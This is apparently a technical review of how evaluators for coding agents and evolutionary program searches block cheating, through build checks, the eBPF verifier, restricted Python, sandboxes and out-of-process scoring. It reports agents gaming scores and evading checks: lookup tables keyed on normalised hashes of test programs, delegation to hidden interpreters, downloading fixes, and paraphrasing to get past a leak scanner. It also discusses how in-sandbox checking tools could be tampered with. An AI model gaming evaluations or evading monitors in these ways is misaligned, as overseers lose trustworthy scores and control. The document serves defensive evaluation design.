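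Copying the C library into the executable is another of these precautions. If the program loaded the system's copy at startup, the agents could replace that copy with one that did extra work.

The last rule removes interpreters from the machine. The process that prepares the machine's files now stops with an error if any Python executable remains anywhere. It identifies executables by their file header, so it also catches renamed copies. The Redis case prompted this rule.

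### Why OCaml needed different rules

OCaml's compiler has no flag that bans unsafe code, and inspecting the executable doesn't always show whether the source contained any. For example, `Obj.magic` lets a program treat a value of one type as a value of any other type, such as a number as text. It only suppresses the compiler's type error and does nothing at run time, so the executable contains no symbol for it.

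Zarov and colleagues therefore ban OCaml's unsafe modules in the source code. This denylist is closer to the Python name lists than to Rust's flag. A complete denylist also has to cover OCaml's syntax for declaring a function whose code is written in C or built into the compiler, because a program can use that syntax without mentioning any module.

OCaml's build files are another problem because some are scripts that the build tool runs. In Rust, the evaluator can use Cargo to check whether a package has a build script. For OCaml, Zarov and colleagues wrote a build-file parser that rejects anything it doesn't recognise. This allowlist will reject some harmless files, but the agents can usually replace an unusual build file with a plain one without changing the program.

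The OCaml program then runs in an inner sandbox under an ordinary user account, which avoids the problem Bubblewrap had with root. C would be harder to check than Rust or OCaml because any C program can read and write raw memory, so the language has no safe subset for a flag to enforce.

### Which rule catches which case

For each case, the table lists a rule that would catch it and an estimate of whether a working inner sandbox would have prevented the cheat. The last row is the case described at the end of this section.

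| Case | Rule that would catch it | Would a working sandbox have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rust server that starts a Python server | No process-spawning functions in the executable; no Python on the machine | Yes, if it hid Python |
| C compiler whose output calls `gcc` | The same ban, applied to the output | Yes, if the output ran inside it and `gcc` was out of reach |
| Python version of git that calls `diff3` | A ban on process spawning in Python source | Yes, if it hid `diff3` |
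| Go parser that contains a copied library | None | No |
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | None | No |

The Rust rules don't apply to the Python program, but AST-GUARD's list would cover the standard way of calling `diff3`. Removing every interpreter isn't an option for a task that requires Python.

No ban on language features would catch the Go parser, because the copied library is ordinary Go code in the submission's own folder. An equivalent of the Rust dependency rule would accept it as part of the submission. An evaluator could compare the submission with the source code of every library on the machine, ignoring names and spacing so that renaming wouldn't hide a copy. It would still need a similarity threshold, since two independently written parsers for the same format will have some code in common. The comparison would also miss a library that the model memorized in training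 and reproduced, unless the evaluator has a copy.

ProgramBench leaves this decision to a judge. In this benchmark, agents receive a compiled program and must write new source code that behaves identically. The instructions, which *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces, forbid agents to look for the original source code and warn that an automated judge will disqualify any solution that takes a shortcut. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) quotes further rules against build scripts that copy the original program and new programs that call an external tool. The evaluator can't remove the original program from the machine, because the agents have to study its behaviour. Build-time checks could enforce the rule against calling other programs more cheaply and consistently than a judge. But a judge could recognise a well-known library under a new name, which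 General Reasoning's rules can't do.

### Whether isolation alone would be enough

Zarov and colleagues decided not to rely on runtime isolation. A sandbox, a restricted user account or a separate grading machine limits what a program can do while it runs, but the program may still contain an entire interpreter or a table of answers. The team keeps the inner sandbox only as an extra layer of defence.

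Their own cases give this argument mixed support. A working sandbox with the right files missing would have stopped three of the four delegations, and the Redis server got through because the sandbox had failed. The argument is much stronger for a program that has an existing library built into it. Suppose a "Rust" SQL engine links to SQLite, a database engine written in C. It starts no other process and needs only the files a genuine engine would need, so even a strict sandbox would let it run. The linking rule would reject it before it ran. Zarov and colleagues include linked libraries in their summary of the delegation they found, so this has probably happened.

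The build-time checks don't fully establish where a program came from either. They can show that the evaluator built the executable from the submitted Rust code and approved libraries, but not who wrote that code, so they would miss a Rust version of the Go case. An interpreter written in Rust would also pass if the agents copied its source into the submission. The checks test only the parts of the claim that a program was written "from scratch" that leave traces in the build.

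Another reason to check the build is that agents tend to find a new route when an evaluator closes one. In a set of bug-fixing tasks called OpenSWE, agents could find the correct fix in the project's version history. After Zarov and colleagues removed that history, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the project or the fix from the internet. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The researchers recommend checking the property that matters instead of blocking each way to break it. The Rust rules partly follow this advice. Their allowlists for linked files and packages cover routes that nobody has thought of, but the ban on process spawning is still a list of function names.

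The published figures don't show how well the rules work. Zarov and colleagues don't report how many programs the rules rejected, or how often agents delegated before and after the change. They do report that strict checks caused errors. In 23 environments, they had to fix checks that blocked honest builds or graders that hid results, but they don't count the two problems separately or say which rules were responsible.

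### Checks that run where the agents work

A static check is only as reliable as the tools that carry it out. General Reasoning's agents have a root shell in the outer sandbox, in sessions that can last more than five hours. While writing a program, they can also rewrite the compiler, the system libraries, the test inputs and the program that runs the platform's commands. In a search like AlphaEvolve, the model only returns text, so nothing can tamper with the machine until a candidate runs.

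Zarov and colleagues therefore trust only what lies outside the sandbox. The reference answers stay on a separate server, and the hidden tests enter the sandbox only for grading. The server also fetches a list of the compiler's files and the test inputs and compares it with a list from the start of the task. The list includes each file's change time, which Linux updates automatically. A program can set a file's modification time to any value, but to forge the change time, an agent would have to reset the clock, which the sandbox forbids. The server repeats the comparison after grading, before it awards any credit.

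This still leaves a gap, because the tools that list the files and read the names in the executable are inside the sandbox. If an agent replaced one tool, that tool's file would show up as changed, but an agent that replaced several could make them hide one another's changes. Zarov and colleagues haven't seen this happen, and a log outside the sandbox records every command, so they could find it later.

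They rejected three ways of closing the gap:

- **Checking the tools' fingerprints.** The tools that calculate the fingerprints are in the same sandbox, so the agents could have replaced those as well.
- **Uploading a clean checker for each check.** An agent with root access controls the shell that starts the checker, and could put the original files back while it runs.
- **Building the program on the server.** This would make tampering in the sandbox irrelevant, but the agents' code would then run next to the reference answers, with network access, on a machine that every session shares.

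A fourth option would be to copy only the source code into a new sandbox that the agents have never touched, and run the build and all the checks there. Zarov and colleagues mention a separate grading sandbox only as a form of runtime isolation, and they are right that it wouldn't reveal what a program contains. But it would let the static checks run with clean tools. Each graded build would need an extra sandbox. An evolutionary search could do this easily because each candidate is just a piece of text.

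The Redis case also raises the question of what to do when the inner sandbox fails. Zarov and colleagues let grading continue and record the failure with the result. They don't refuse to run the program, because an agent could then break the inner sandbox on purpose and turn every bad grade into an error, which would end the session without a grade. Refusing is better in evolutionary search, where a candidate gains nothing by causing an error.

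### A lookup table in place of a compiler

The strongest evidence against relying on these checks comes from one of the same environments, the C compiler task. By design, the agents could read the test programs. They also had `gcc`, which the build needs to assemble and link code, but which can compile the test programs too and so supply the correct output for each one.

One agent ran `gcc` on the available test programs and stored the outputs in a table. Its "compiler" looked up each program it received and returned the stored output. It didn't need unsafe code, a second process or an outside library. A table is ordinary data, and real compilers contain many tables, so a rule against them would also reject legitimate compilers.

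Zarov and colleagues had expected lookup tables, so their evaluator tested each compiler on altered copies of the programs, with different variable names and spacing. The agent got around this by removing the comments and spaces from each program, replacing every name with the same placeholder, and using a hash of the result (a short code calculated from the text) as the key to the table. The example below shows the effect on one line of C.

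| Line in the test program | After simplification | Same key as the original? |
|---|---|---|
| `int total = price + 10;` | `int NAME = NAME + 10 ;` | (original) |
| `int x   =   y + 10; /* sum */` | `int NAME = NAME + 10 ;` | Yes |
| `int total = price + 0xA;` | `int NAME = NAME + 0xA ;` | No |
| `int total = (price + 10);` | `int NAME = ( NAME + 10 ) ;` | No |

All four lines do the same thing, since `0xA` is another way of writing 10. The evaluator only made changes like the one in the second row, so the table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, more than four times the best honest score of 289.

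The researchers then tried changes like those in the last two rows, writing numbers in other forms, adding unnecessary brackets and inserting statements that do nothing. The table's miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6%. If they used the same 518 programs, about seven still matched.

An agent could respond by simplifying the programs further, for example by converting all numbers to one form and removing extra brackets. Each new kind of alteration may lead to a better method of simplification. Zarov and colleagues think the complete fix is to generate new test programs for every build, because an agent's table can't contain the outputs of programs that didn't exist when the agent made the table. The evaluator can calculate the correct outputs on its own server, where the agents can't read them.

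Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, independently found almost the same cheat in an automated search. Their benchmark gives agents one set of tests and keeps a second set hidden. On its C compiler task, OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through `gcc` and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the search had produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it chose the table because it selected programs by their visible scores.

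Hidden tests exposed this table without anyone inspecting the code. A smaller difference between visible and hidden scores is harder to interpret. Outside their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It compiled nearly all valid programs correctly, and most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs. This happened because the tests used during its development had never included invalid programs, not because anyone had cheated.

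A program that gives the same answer for every input is the smallest possible lookup table. In another of General Reasoning's environments, where agents built an interpreter for WebAssembly (a compact code format that web browsers run), a program that printed `error` for every input earned 75% of the best honest score. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended on exactly that score. Zarov and colleagues fixed faults of this kind in 16 environments, and faults involving larger tables in two. They mostly changed the scoring to give credit only for doing better than a constant answer or a guess. They now also test each scoring rule on programs that always give the same answer, which should score about zero.

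## Restricting the language itself: the eBPF verifier and restricted Python

Even when the Rust compiler bans unsafe code, programs can still open files, start processes and link to outside libraries, so General Reasoning needed many other rules. A more thorough approach is to accept only candidates written in a language without these features. A designer can start with a small language and add what the task needs, as Linux does with eBPF, or start with a large language and remove features, as several projects have tried with Python. Starting with a small language has a much better record, but it only suits small programs.

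### What the eBPF verifier proves

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a faulty program running inside it can crash the whole machine. eBPF is a restricted instruction set for programs that run inside the Linux kernel. It lets developers change how the kernel behaves, such as how it handles network traffic, without rewriting the kernel. They usually write the program in C and compile it to eBPF instructions. Before loading the program, the kernel runs a static check called the verifier, which rejects any program it can't show to be safe.

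The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes how the kernel checks a program in two steps. The verifier first maps the program's jumps and rejects unreachable instructions and loops, although newer kernels accept loops that the verifier can show will end. It then simulates the program along every possible path and records what kind of value each register, a small storage slot in the processor, could hold. At the start, register R1 holds a pointer, which is the memory address of data that the kernel supplied. If the program copies R1 to R2, the verifier records that R2 holds the same kind of pointer. If the program adds R1 to itself, the result isn't a meaningful address, so the verifier treats it as an ordinary number, which the program can't use to read memory.

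eBPF programs keep data in tables called maps. The following code looks up a network link's delay:

```c
long *delay = bpf_map_lookup_elem(&delays, &link);
if (delay == 0)
    return 0;
return *delay;
```

| Code | What the verifier works out |
|---|---|
| The lookup | `delay` is either a valid address or zero, which means there is no such entry |
| The test and first return | If `delay` is zero, the program ends without using it |
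| The last line | On the only remaining path, `delay` is a valid address, so the program may read from it |

Without the test, the verifier would reject the program, even if the entry always existed in practice. *NCCLbpf* (2026) describes a system that runs eBPF policies inside NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. It gives an example with two such tests, and the verifier rejects the program if either is missing.

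A program that passes has three main properties:

- **Bounded execution.** It can't run forever. Linux also rejects a program if the verifier has simulated a million instructions without finishing.
- **Checked memory access.** Every direct read or write is to memory that the verifier has shown to be valid.
- **Permitted helper functions only.** eBPF has no standard library. For anything beyond basic computation, a program calls helper functions in the kernel, and each type of program has its own list of permitted helpers. None of them starts a process.

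Google's list and AST-GUARD's standard bans allow any feature they don't list. The eBPF verifier instead rejects any program that calls an unlisted helper or accesses memory in a way it can't verify as safe. It checks the compiled instructions, so renaming a function in the source makes no difference. Someone still has to choose the permitted helpers carefully, because tracing programs, for example, may call one that copies data from almost anywhere in the kernel's memory.

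The verifier rejects some safe programs. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) gives five examples in which an unsafe operation sits on a branch that can never run. The standard verifier rejects all five because it doesn't detect that the branch is dead, while the paper's modified version accepts them. But the two versions gave the same verdict on all 5,563 existing test configurations. This suggests that the problem is rare in existing eBPF code, but developers write that code to satisfy the verifier, so code from a language model may trigger the problem more often.

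A bug in the verifier can also cause it to accept an unsafe program. Kernel developers look for such bugs with syzkaller, a tool that generates test programs automatically. According to *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026), one collection of these programs exercised only 47% of the verifier's main file. Accepting an unsafe candidate would be more serious here than in most searches, because the candidate runs inside the kernel.

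### Kernel policies written by language models

*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena et al., 2025) describes PolicySmith, an evolutionary program search for policies, the small decision rules inside computer systems. The user supplies an evaluator, a checker and a template. The template specifies the function the language model must write and states its restrictions in plain English. The model may ignore those restrictions, so the checker enforces them. For kernel code, the checker is the eBPF verifier.

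The kernel task was congestion control, which sets how much data a computer may send before it receives an acknowledgement. Sending too little leaves the link idle, while sending too much makes packets queue. Dwivedula and colleagues put the bookkeeping in a kernel module and had the model write only the decision function. This function runs as an eBPF program, reads measurements such as the shortest round-trip time, and writes its result to a map.

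Of 100 candidates, 63 passed the verifier at the first attempt, another 19 passed after the model saw the error messages, and 18 never passed. The most common faults were floating-point arithmetic and divisions with no check for zero. eBPF has no floating-point instructions, so some of the faulty candidates probably failed to compile and never reached the verifier. In a separate task that involved writing web cache rules outside the kernel, 92% of candidates compiled at the first attempt.

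Showing the model the verifier's error messages is safer than showing it those from a forbidden-name check, which can help it evade the check. If the verifier rejects a program because a divisor might be zero, the model can fix the fault by adding a test for zero. As long as the verifier is sound, a candidate can pass only if it is safe in the ways the verifier tests.

The verifier's error messages are often unhelpful, though. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections and found that 47% returned only `EINVAL`, the general code for an invalid argument. One message had as many as nine different causes. The verifier reports the instruction where it stopped, but the mistake may be much earlier, where the program lost the information showing that an address was valid. The researchers built bpfix,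 a tool that finds this earlier point, and a benchmark of 75 repair tasks for language models. Clearer messages might have helped fix some of PolicySmith's remaining 18 candidates.

The candidates that passed used between 23% and 98% of the capacity of an emulated 12 Mbps link, and their average queuing delay ranged from 2 to 40 milliseconds. Dwivedula and colleagues were testing whether a model could write acceptable kernel code, and they report no comparison with existing congestion-control algorithms. The results therefore do not show that a search under the verifier finds better algorithms.

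#### SchedCP

*Towards Agentic OS* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) deals with the scheduler, which decides which program runs on which processor and when. Linux accepts schedulers written in eBPF through the sched_ext framework. The researchers first had Claude Code start from an empty folder and write a very simple scheduler that runs tasks in order of arrival. One of three attempts succeeded, taking 33 minutes and costing $6. That scheduler was slower than Linux's default on some workloads.

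They then built SchedCP, which gives agents tools to analyse a workload and a library of existing schedulers to reuse. New code must pass three checks. It first goes through the kernel's verifier, then through a static analysis for scheduling faults that the verifier misses, such as never giving some task a turn. Finally, the scheduler runs in a small virtual machine. SchedCP gradually deploys a scheduler that passes all three checks and withdraws it if performance falls.

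With SchedCP, an agent generated schedulers that reduced average latency by 20% on eight batch workloads, spending $0.45 and 2.5 minutes on each. The agent also made the Linux kernel compile 1.79 times as fast as under the default scheduler and improved throughput on a scheduling benchmark by a factor of 1.60. Those two gains came from choosing and configuring existing schedulers, so they don't show how good the agent's own code was. Zheng, Hu and colleagues say that every experiment produced a working scheduler or configuration, but they don't report how many candidates the verifier rejected.

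### What a verified policy can still do wrong

The verifier doesn't assess whether a policy makes good decisions. One of PolicySmith's candidates was a valid eBPF program but left 77% of the link unused. *NCCLbpf* reports that its verifier can't prevent wrong decisions, resource exhaustion, information leaks through side effects such as timing, or bugs in the trusted code. sched_ext therefore also has a runtime check. According to *MorphSched* (2026), which describes a system that generates Linux schedulers, sched_ext can remove a scheduler that leaves tasks stalled.

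A policy that the verifier would accept can also suit the test workload but do badly on others. In SchedCP's batch workloads, each batch had 39 short tasks and one long one, and the agent chose to run the longest first. With many processors, this lets the long task run alongside the short ones, so the whole batch finishes sooner. On a single processor, a batch of one ten-minute task and 39 one-second tasks would take 639 seconds in any order, but tasks would finish after an average of 619.5 seconds if the longest went first and 35.5 seconds if it went last.

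PolicySmith's cache experiment gives a measure of how much the workload matters, although it took place in a simulator and not under the eBPF verifier. A cache holds copies of frequently used data, and the policy decides which item to remove when space runs out. Dwivedula and colleagues ran eight searches, each of which scored 500 candidates on one trace, a recording of real requests. On its own trace, every winning policy matched or beat all 14 established methods. They then tried each policy on the other traces from the same source:

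| Source of traces | Number of traces | Share on which each policy beat all 14 methods |
|---|---|---|
| CloudPhysics | 105 | 14%, 31%, 42% and 48% |
| Microsoft Research | 14 | 21%, 57%, 57% and 64% |

Dwivedula and colleagues conclude that the policies don't overfit to a single trace. That is reasonable for the better ones, since beating 14 methods at once is hard. It is harder to accept for the policy that did so on only 21% of the Microsoft traces, which is three traces and presumably includes the one it was evolved on. The researchers don't regard this as a failure, because they want policies tailored to one setting. But anyone who deploys such a policy needs the evaluator's workload to resemble the real one, and no static check can establish that.

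The score can also reward the wrong behaviour. If an evaluator scored a congestion policy only on how much of a link's capacity it used, the search would favour policies that keep the queue full. On PolicySmith's link, a 40-millisecond queue holds about 60 kilobytes, and every new packet has to wait behind that data.

### Why Python is hard to cut down

In Python, almost everything a program handles is an object, including functions, modules and error reports, and objects contain references to other objects. A function refers to the variables of the module that defined it, a module refers to the modules it has imported, and an error report refers to the functions that were running when the error occurred. If a checker blocks the name `open`, the function itself stays in memory, and a candidate may still reach it by following references from a permitted object.

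A designer has to block every such route. With 200 independent routes and a 99% chance of finding each one, the designer would have about a 13% chance of finding them all. eBPF largely avoids this problem because its programs work with numbers and pointers whose types the verifier tracks, and a pointer to one piece of data doesn't give access to everything else.

#### rexec and pysandbox

The first attempt to restrict Python was for the web. According to Python documentation from the 1990s, the Grail web browser could download small Python programs from anywhere on the internet and run them. Trusted code was supposed to place such a program in a "padded cell" with limited permissions. The `rexec` module did this by supplying restricted versions of `import`, `exec` and `eval`, and allowing access only to modules and functions its designers considered safe.

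Python's developers disabled the `rexec` module in version 2.3 because of what the Python documentation's *Restricted Execution* calls "not readily fixable security holes", and removed it in Python 3. The documentation's *rexec* page remains only to help people read old code.

Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, tried again in 2010 with pysandbox, which ran untrusted code in a separate namespace and hid dangerous functions from it. It used an allowlist for built-in functions and a denylist for object attributes (Stinner, 2011, *Python jails*). Stinner (2012), in *Add a frozendict builtin type*, described the design as mostly a denylist, so anything he had left out would be a vulnerability.

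In *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013), Stinner told other developers how people had repeatedly broken his sandbox. Three months after the first release, someone found a way to alter the table of built-in functions. Stinner blocked the ordinary operations that made this possible, but someone then found another with the same effect. In 2013, participants in a security challenge found two more vulnerabilities in less than a day. The first was a built-in function whose error messages could reveal file contents. The second let code follow references from an error report, through stack frames, to the trusted code's variables. The SWE-fficiency patches also used stack frames to recognise the timer.

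Stinner called pysandbox "broken by design" because its security depended on the whole of Python's core, including more than 126,000 lines of C, where a single bug could be enough for an escape. The restrictions also prevented programs from deleting dictionary entries, and he judged pysandbox impractical for anything more complex than evaluating "1+(2*3)". In the notice on the project's repository, vstinner's *pysandbox*, he now advises putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox.

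Nick Coghlan, another core developer, agreed. He wrote in a reply under *The pysandbox project is broken* that the only isolation he trusted even remotely was the kind the operating system provides, such as Linux containers (Coghlan, 2013). He added that even Lua, a much smaller language, is hard to secure from within.

#### RestrictedPython

RestrictedPython, which grew out of web publishing systems where users write scripts through a browser, takes an approach closer to eBPF's. It permits only a subset of Python's grammar, and it replaces Python's compiler function with one that rejects anything outside that subset. It also generally blocks any library that isn't on an allowlist. The new compiler turns each attribute access into a call to a guard function, which decides at run time whether to allow it. This improves on a purely static list because the guard can examine the object as well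 as the attribute's name.

The maintainers warn that compiling code this way isn't sufficient as a sandbox. The surrounding application must also supply restricted built-in functions and suitable guards. Even then, the RestrictedPython documentation describes the tool as "not a sandbox system or a secured environment". It says the tool helps developers define a trusted environment for running untrusted code. Safety therefore depends largely on how well each developer sets up that environment.

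RestrictedPython is still active, with a release in May 2026, but keeping it safe requires keeping up with changes in Python. In November 2022, version 6.0 began to support `try/except*`, a new way of handling several errors at once. A bug in Python's interpreter let code use this construct to bypass the restrictions, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025). RestrictedPython 8.0 withdrew the construct in January 2025. An allowlist blocks new features only until someone adds them to it, and a construct that looks harmless may still expose a bug in the interpreter.

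#### The smolagents executor

Hugging Face's smolagents is a library for building agents that act by writing Python. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the library's local executor parses that code into a syntax tree and carries out the operations itself, one at a time, instead of passing the code to the normal Python interpreter. It raises an error at any operation its developers haven't defined, allows imports only from an allowlist, and stops after a fixed number of operations.

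Permitted libraries are a weak point in this design. The guide warns that an innocuous module such as `random` can give access to harmful ones, because it keeps references to modules it uses internally. It also says that code allowed to use an image library could fill the disk with pictures. *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, a later record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes an escape from version 1.14.0 that exploited permitted modules and functions.

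Hugging Face has given conflicting descriptions of the executor's security. The guide for version 1.13.0 said that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. In May 2026, Roucher wrote in *smolagents 1.25.0* that the executor can be bypassed and "must not be used as a security boundary". But Hugging Face's reference page for the same version, *Python code executors*, described it as "suitable for running untrusted code". For version 1.26.0, Hugging Face replaced that phrase with a statement that the executor is not a security sandbox.

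People trying to escape pysandbox found its flaws, whereas a language model in an evolutionary search is usually just trying to raise a score. The smolagents guide reports that the executor had been used for various tasks with no observed damage, which suggests that accidental escapes are rare. However, a search rewards any escape that raises the score, and models have probably seen descriptions of known escapes in their training data. Restricted Python is still useful for stopping accidents and obvious cheats early, but the maintainers of all four projects have withdrawn or disclaimed it as a security boundary.

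### Searches that can only write permitted code

In grammar-guided genetic programming, an older form of evolutionary program search, the designer writes a grammar and the search builds every candidate from its rules. The check for forbidden constructs becomes unnecessary because the search can't produce any. A small grammar for PolicySmith's cache task might look like this:

```text
score   → score + score | score * score | number | feature
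feature → count | last_access | size
```

The vertical bars separate alternatives. Starting from `score`, the search could choose a sum, then expand its two parts to get `count * 20 + last_access`. To alter this candidate, the search replaces one part with another that the same rule allows, so `20` could become `size`. The rules can't produce an import, a function call or an attribute, so the candidate can read only three numbers about a cached item.

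The software that runs a language model can also enforce a grammar by ruling out, at each step, any continuation that the grammar doesn't permit. PolicySmith uses a looser template that describes the permitted constructs in words and leaves enforcement to the checker. The model wastes some attempts as a result, but the designer doesn't have to write a complete grammar in advance.

The grammar above can express the two simple policies that PolicySmith started from, which keep the most recently or most frequently used items. It can't express the best policy from the first search, which uses conditions, compares each item with the rest of the cache, and gives extra weight to items the cache had recently removed. A designer could add a rule for each of these, but only after thinking of them, and an evolutionary search is most valuable when it finds something its designer hadn't thought of.

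### What a smaller language costs

The loss from restricting the language depends on the task. A merge sort of a million integers makes about 20 million comparisons, so an ordinary loop for it in eBPF would exceed the verifier's limit of a million simulated instructions. A search for faster GPU kernels needs a language that can control the GPU, and a harness for a language model needs to handle long and unpredictable text. All three would be hard to write in eBPF or a grammar of arithmetic.

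Restricting libraries often limits programs more than restricting syntax does. The maintainers of Plone, a web publishing system that uses RestrictedPython, say in *About RestrictedPython* that they can't vet all of Python's libraries for safety, so they mark only a few modules, such as `math` and `random`, as safe to import. A scientific program would usually need NumPy as well, but NumPy has its own functions for reading and writing files, so adding it to the allowlist would restore some of the file access that the restrictions were meant to remove.

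PolicySmith makes a restricted language less limiting by dividing the work. Trusted code handles the data structures and measurements, and the candidate only makes a decision, such as how much data to send or which item to remove. The candidate then needs little more than arithmetic and conditions, which a small language can provide. However, fixing too much in advance also limits the search. Dwivedula and colleagues considered keeping the data structures of an existing cache policy and evolving only its decisions, but rejected this because the search could not have found a policy that needed other information. They instead gave candidates many measurements, including a history of removed items, which the best policy from the first search used.

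## Isolating the candidate from the scorer at run time

A cache policy can be written in a restricted language, but a candidate that needs NumPy, a GPU or a compiler has to run as ordinary code. The evaluator can run that code where it can't reach the answers or the score. The table lists seven ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest. The overheads are order-of-magnitude estimates for a Linux server and exclude the candidate's own computation.

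| Mechanism | What it stops | What it leaves open | Rough cost per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Changing the evaluator's variables, functions or clock in memory | Files, the network, other programs | Tens of milliseconds to start Python, or seconds with a library like PyTorch |
| Dropped privileges | Opening the evaluator's private files or interrupting it | Files that any user may read, the network, other programs | Almost nothing |
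| System-call filtering | Chosen requests to the kernel, such as starting a program | Misuse of permitted requests, kernel bugs | Under a microsecond per system call |
| Container | Access to the host's files, processes and network | Kernel bugs, anything inside the container | A few tenths of a second |
| gVisor | Most direct contact with the host's kernel | Bugs in gVisor, anything inside the sandbox | Similar start-up, but programs that make many system calls can run several times slower |
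| Virtual machine | Direct contact with the host's kernel | Bugs in the virtualisation software, anything inside the machine | An eighth of a second for a minimal machine, up to tens of seconds for a full one |
| WebAssembly | Everything except the functions the host supplies | Bugs in the runtime, misuse of those functions | Under a millisecond once compiled, but computation is often tens of percent slower |

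### How the mechanisms work

Running the candidate in a separate process stops it from searching its callers' variables for the reference answer, because the operating system gives each process its own memory. The evaluator sends the input through a pipe and reads the answer back. This separation can fail if the evaluator creates the new process by copying itself, because the copy includes any answers it was holding. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested an equation-finding system called LLM-SR that ran candidates in such a copy, with the test data in memory, although no candidate looked for it. The separation can also fail if the evaluator accepts replies in Python's pickle format, which, unlike JSON, can run code when loaded.

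The evaluator drops privileges by starting the candidate under a user account that owns nothing of value. It can also limit the candidate's memory, processor time and number of processes.

**System-call filtering.** A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data. Linux's seccomp attaches a small filter to a process, and the kernel runs the filter on every system call. A filter that blocks calls to start programs works however the candidate's source code expresses them. But the filter can examine only the call's number and direct arguments. A file's name is stored elsewhere in memory, so the filter can't identify which file the program is trying to open. Landlock adds rules about file paths, which is presumably why *Evolution Under Fire* uses both.

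A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the other processes on the machine. All containers on a machine share one kernel, so a kernel bug can allow a candidate to escape the container. The candidate can also use anything the designer put in the container, such as a sort utility.

Google's gVisor places a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the candidate and the host. This kernel handles most system calls itself, which makes some of them slower. That can distort a search for fast code, because a candidate may score well by avoiding the slower calls but run no faster on a normal machine.

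A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor helps isolate it from the host. Amazon's Firecracker starts quickly because it leaves out most of the devices that a full virtual machine emulates. GPU work is harder to isolate. A virtual machine usually needs a whole GPU or a hardware partition of one, while a container normally gives the candidate direct access to the host's GPU driver.

**WebAssembly.** A WebAssembly module can't make system calls. Like an eBPF program, it can call only the functions its host provides. Some runtimes can also count instructions, so an evaluator can limit each candidate to the same number. Peng and colleagues found that four of their 90 final programs for packing and scheduling tuned their own parameters until a time limit ran out, so their scores depended on how busy the machine was. An instruction limit would help with this problem. However, WebAssembly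 can't run ordinary GPU kernels, and many Python libraries need a special build.

#### Whether the cost matters

When a language model writes the candidates, starting a sandbox usually accounts for little of the time and money spent on each one. In one setting, Ishibashi and colleagues spent $391 on 338 candidates, or more than a dollar each, and each candidate took about 12 minutes of agent time. Even a virtual machine that took 30 seconds to start would add only about 4% to that time.

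Container startup time matters more when the evaluation is very short. If sorting a list takes 10 milliseconds and starting a container takes 300, the container makes the evaluation 31 times as long. Testing many lists in one container spreads the startup time across them. Reusing the container for the next candidate saves more time, but files left by the previous candidate may still be there.

#### What to put on each side

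The table ranks sandboxes by how hard they are to escape, but that difficulty doesn't protect an evaluator that is inside the sandbox with the candidate. Ishibashi and colleagues give each agent its own Git worktree, a separate working directory linked to a shared code repository. This stops agents from accidentally overwriting one another's work, and it let four agents finish 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast as one. It does not provide the "complete filesystem isolation" they describe, because a worktree is an ordinary directory and doesn't prevent a program from opening files elsewhere. The starting repository also contains the evaluation code, so each agent's worktree includes a copy of the scorer.

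A sandbox can also fail. General Reasoning's didn't start and reported no error. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents the company was evaluating reached outside systems in July 2026.

### Evo-Bench: keeping the answers on the other side

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had to isolate the scorer in *Evo-Bench* from a model that was allowed to read the answers. The benchmark measures how well a language model, called the evolver, can improve the harness code around another model. The evolver can have its harness scored up to 20 times on 160 validation tasks. The final score comes from 448 other tasks.

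The evolver can read the validation tasks' expected answers, along with full records of what the harness did on each task. The researchers consider this necessary for diagnosing failures, but it means the evolver could pass the answers to the harness. They separate the two as follows:

- The evolver can write only to the harness and to a scratch directory.
- Each evaluation uses a fixed snapshot of the harness, which can't change while the tasks run.
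- The harness receives a public version of each task, with the answer and scoring fields removed, and an empty workspace. The evolver's notes, the validation records and the final tasks aren't in its sandbox at all.
- The scorers, the list of tasks and the count of evaluations stay on the host.

The snapshot matters because the evolver can keep working during an evaluation. Without a snapshot, the evolver could edit the harness halfway through, and the score would not correspond to any single version of the harness.

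These measures protect the scoring program and the answer files, but the snapshot itself can carry information across the boundary. For example, an evolver could write the 160 validation answers into the harness as ordinary text. Huang and colleagues scan the source code for such leaks. The validation answers also don't help with the final tasks, so leaking them is much less rewarding.

The network is harder to control because many of the tasks require a web search, and they come from five established benchmarks whose answers may be online. The researchers scan the output of the web and shell tools for signs of answer keys and benchmark files. A task scores zero if protected content reaches the harness, but a failed attempt to find such content carries no penalty.

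A model can get around that scan by paraphrasing or encoding what it found. To catch this, an auditor based on OpenAI's Codex reads the complete record of every run. It caught only one of the nine evolvers, MiniMax M3, evading the scan. The researchers set the affected scores to zero, which left MiniMax M3 in fifth place with 41.4 points. They don't report its score before the correction or the number of affected tasks, so it is unknown how much the evasion had raised its score.

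### RealisticTritonBench: timing a kernel from outside

Many of the GPU cheats in *SOL-ExecBench* worked because the kernel and the timer ran in the same process. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) runs the timer in a separate process. Its 31 tasks come from real changes to PyTorch and to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models for users. Each generated kernel replaces the original inside the full program. The timing process then sends requests to the language model and measures how long the first piece of text takes to arrive and how long each later piece takes. Another test checks whether the model still answers benchmark questions as accurately as before.

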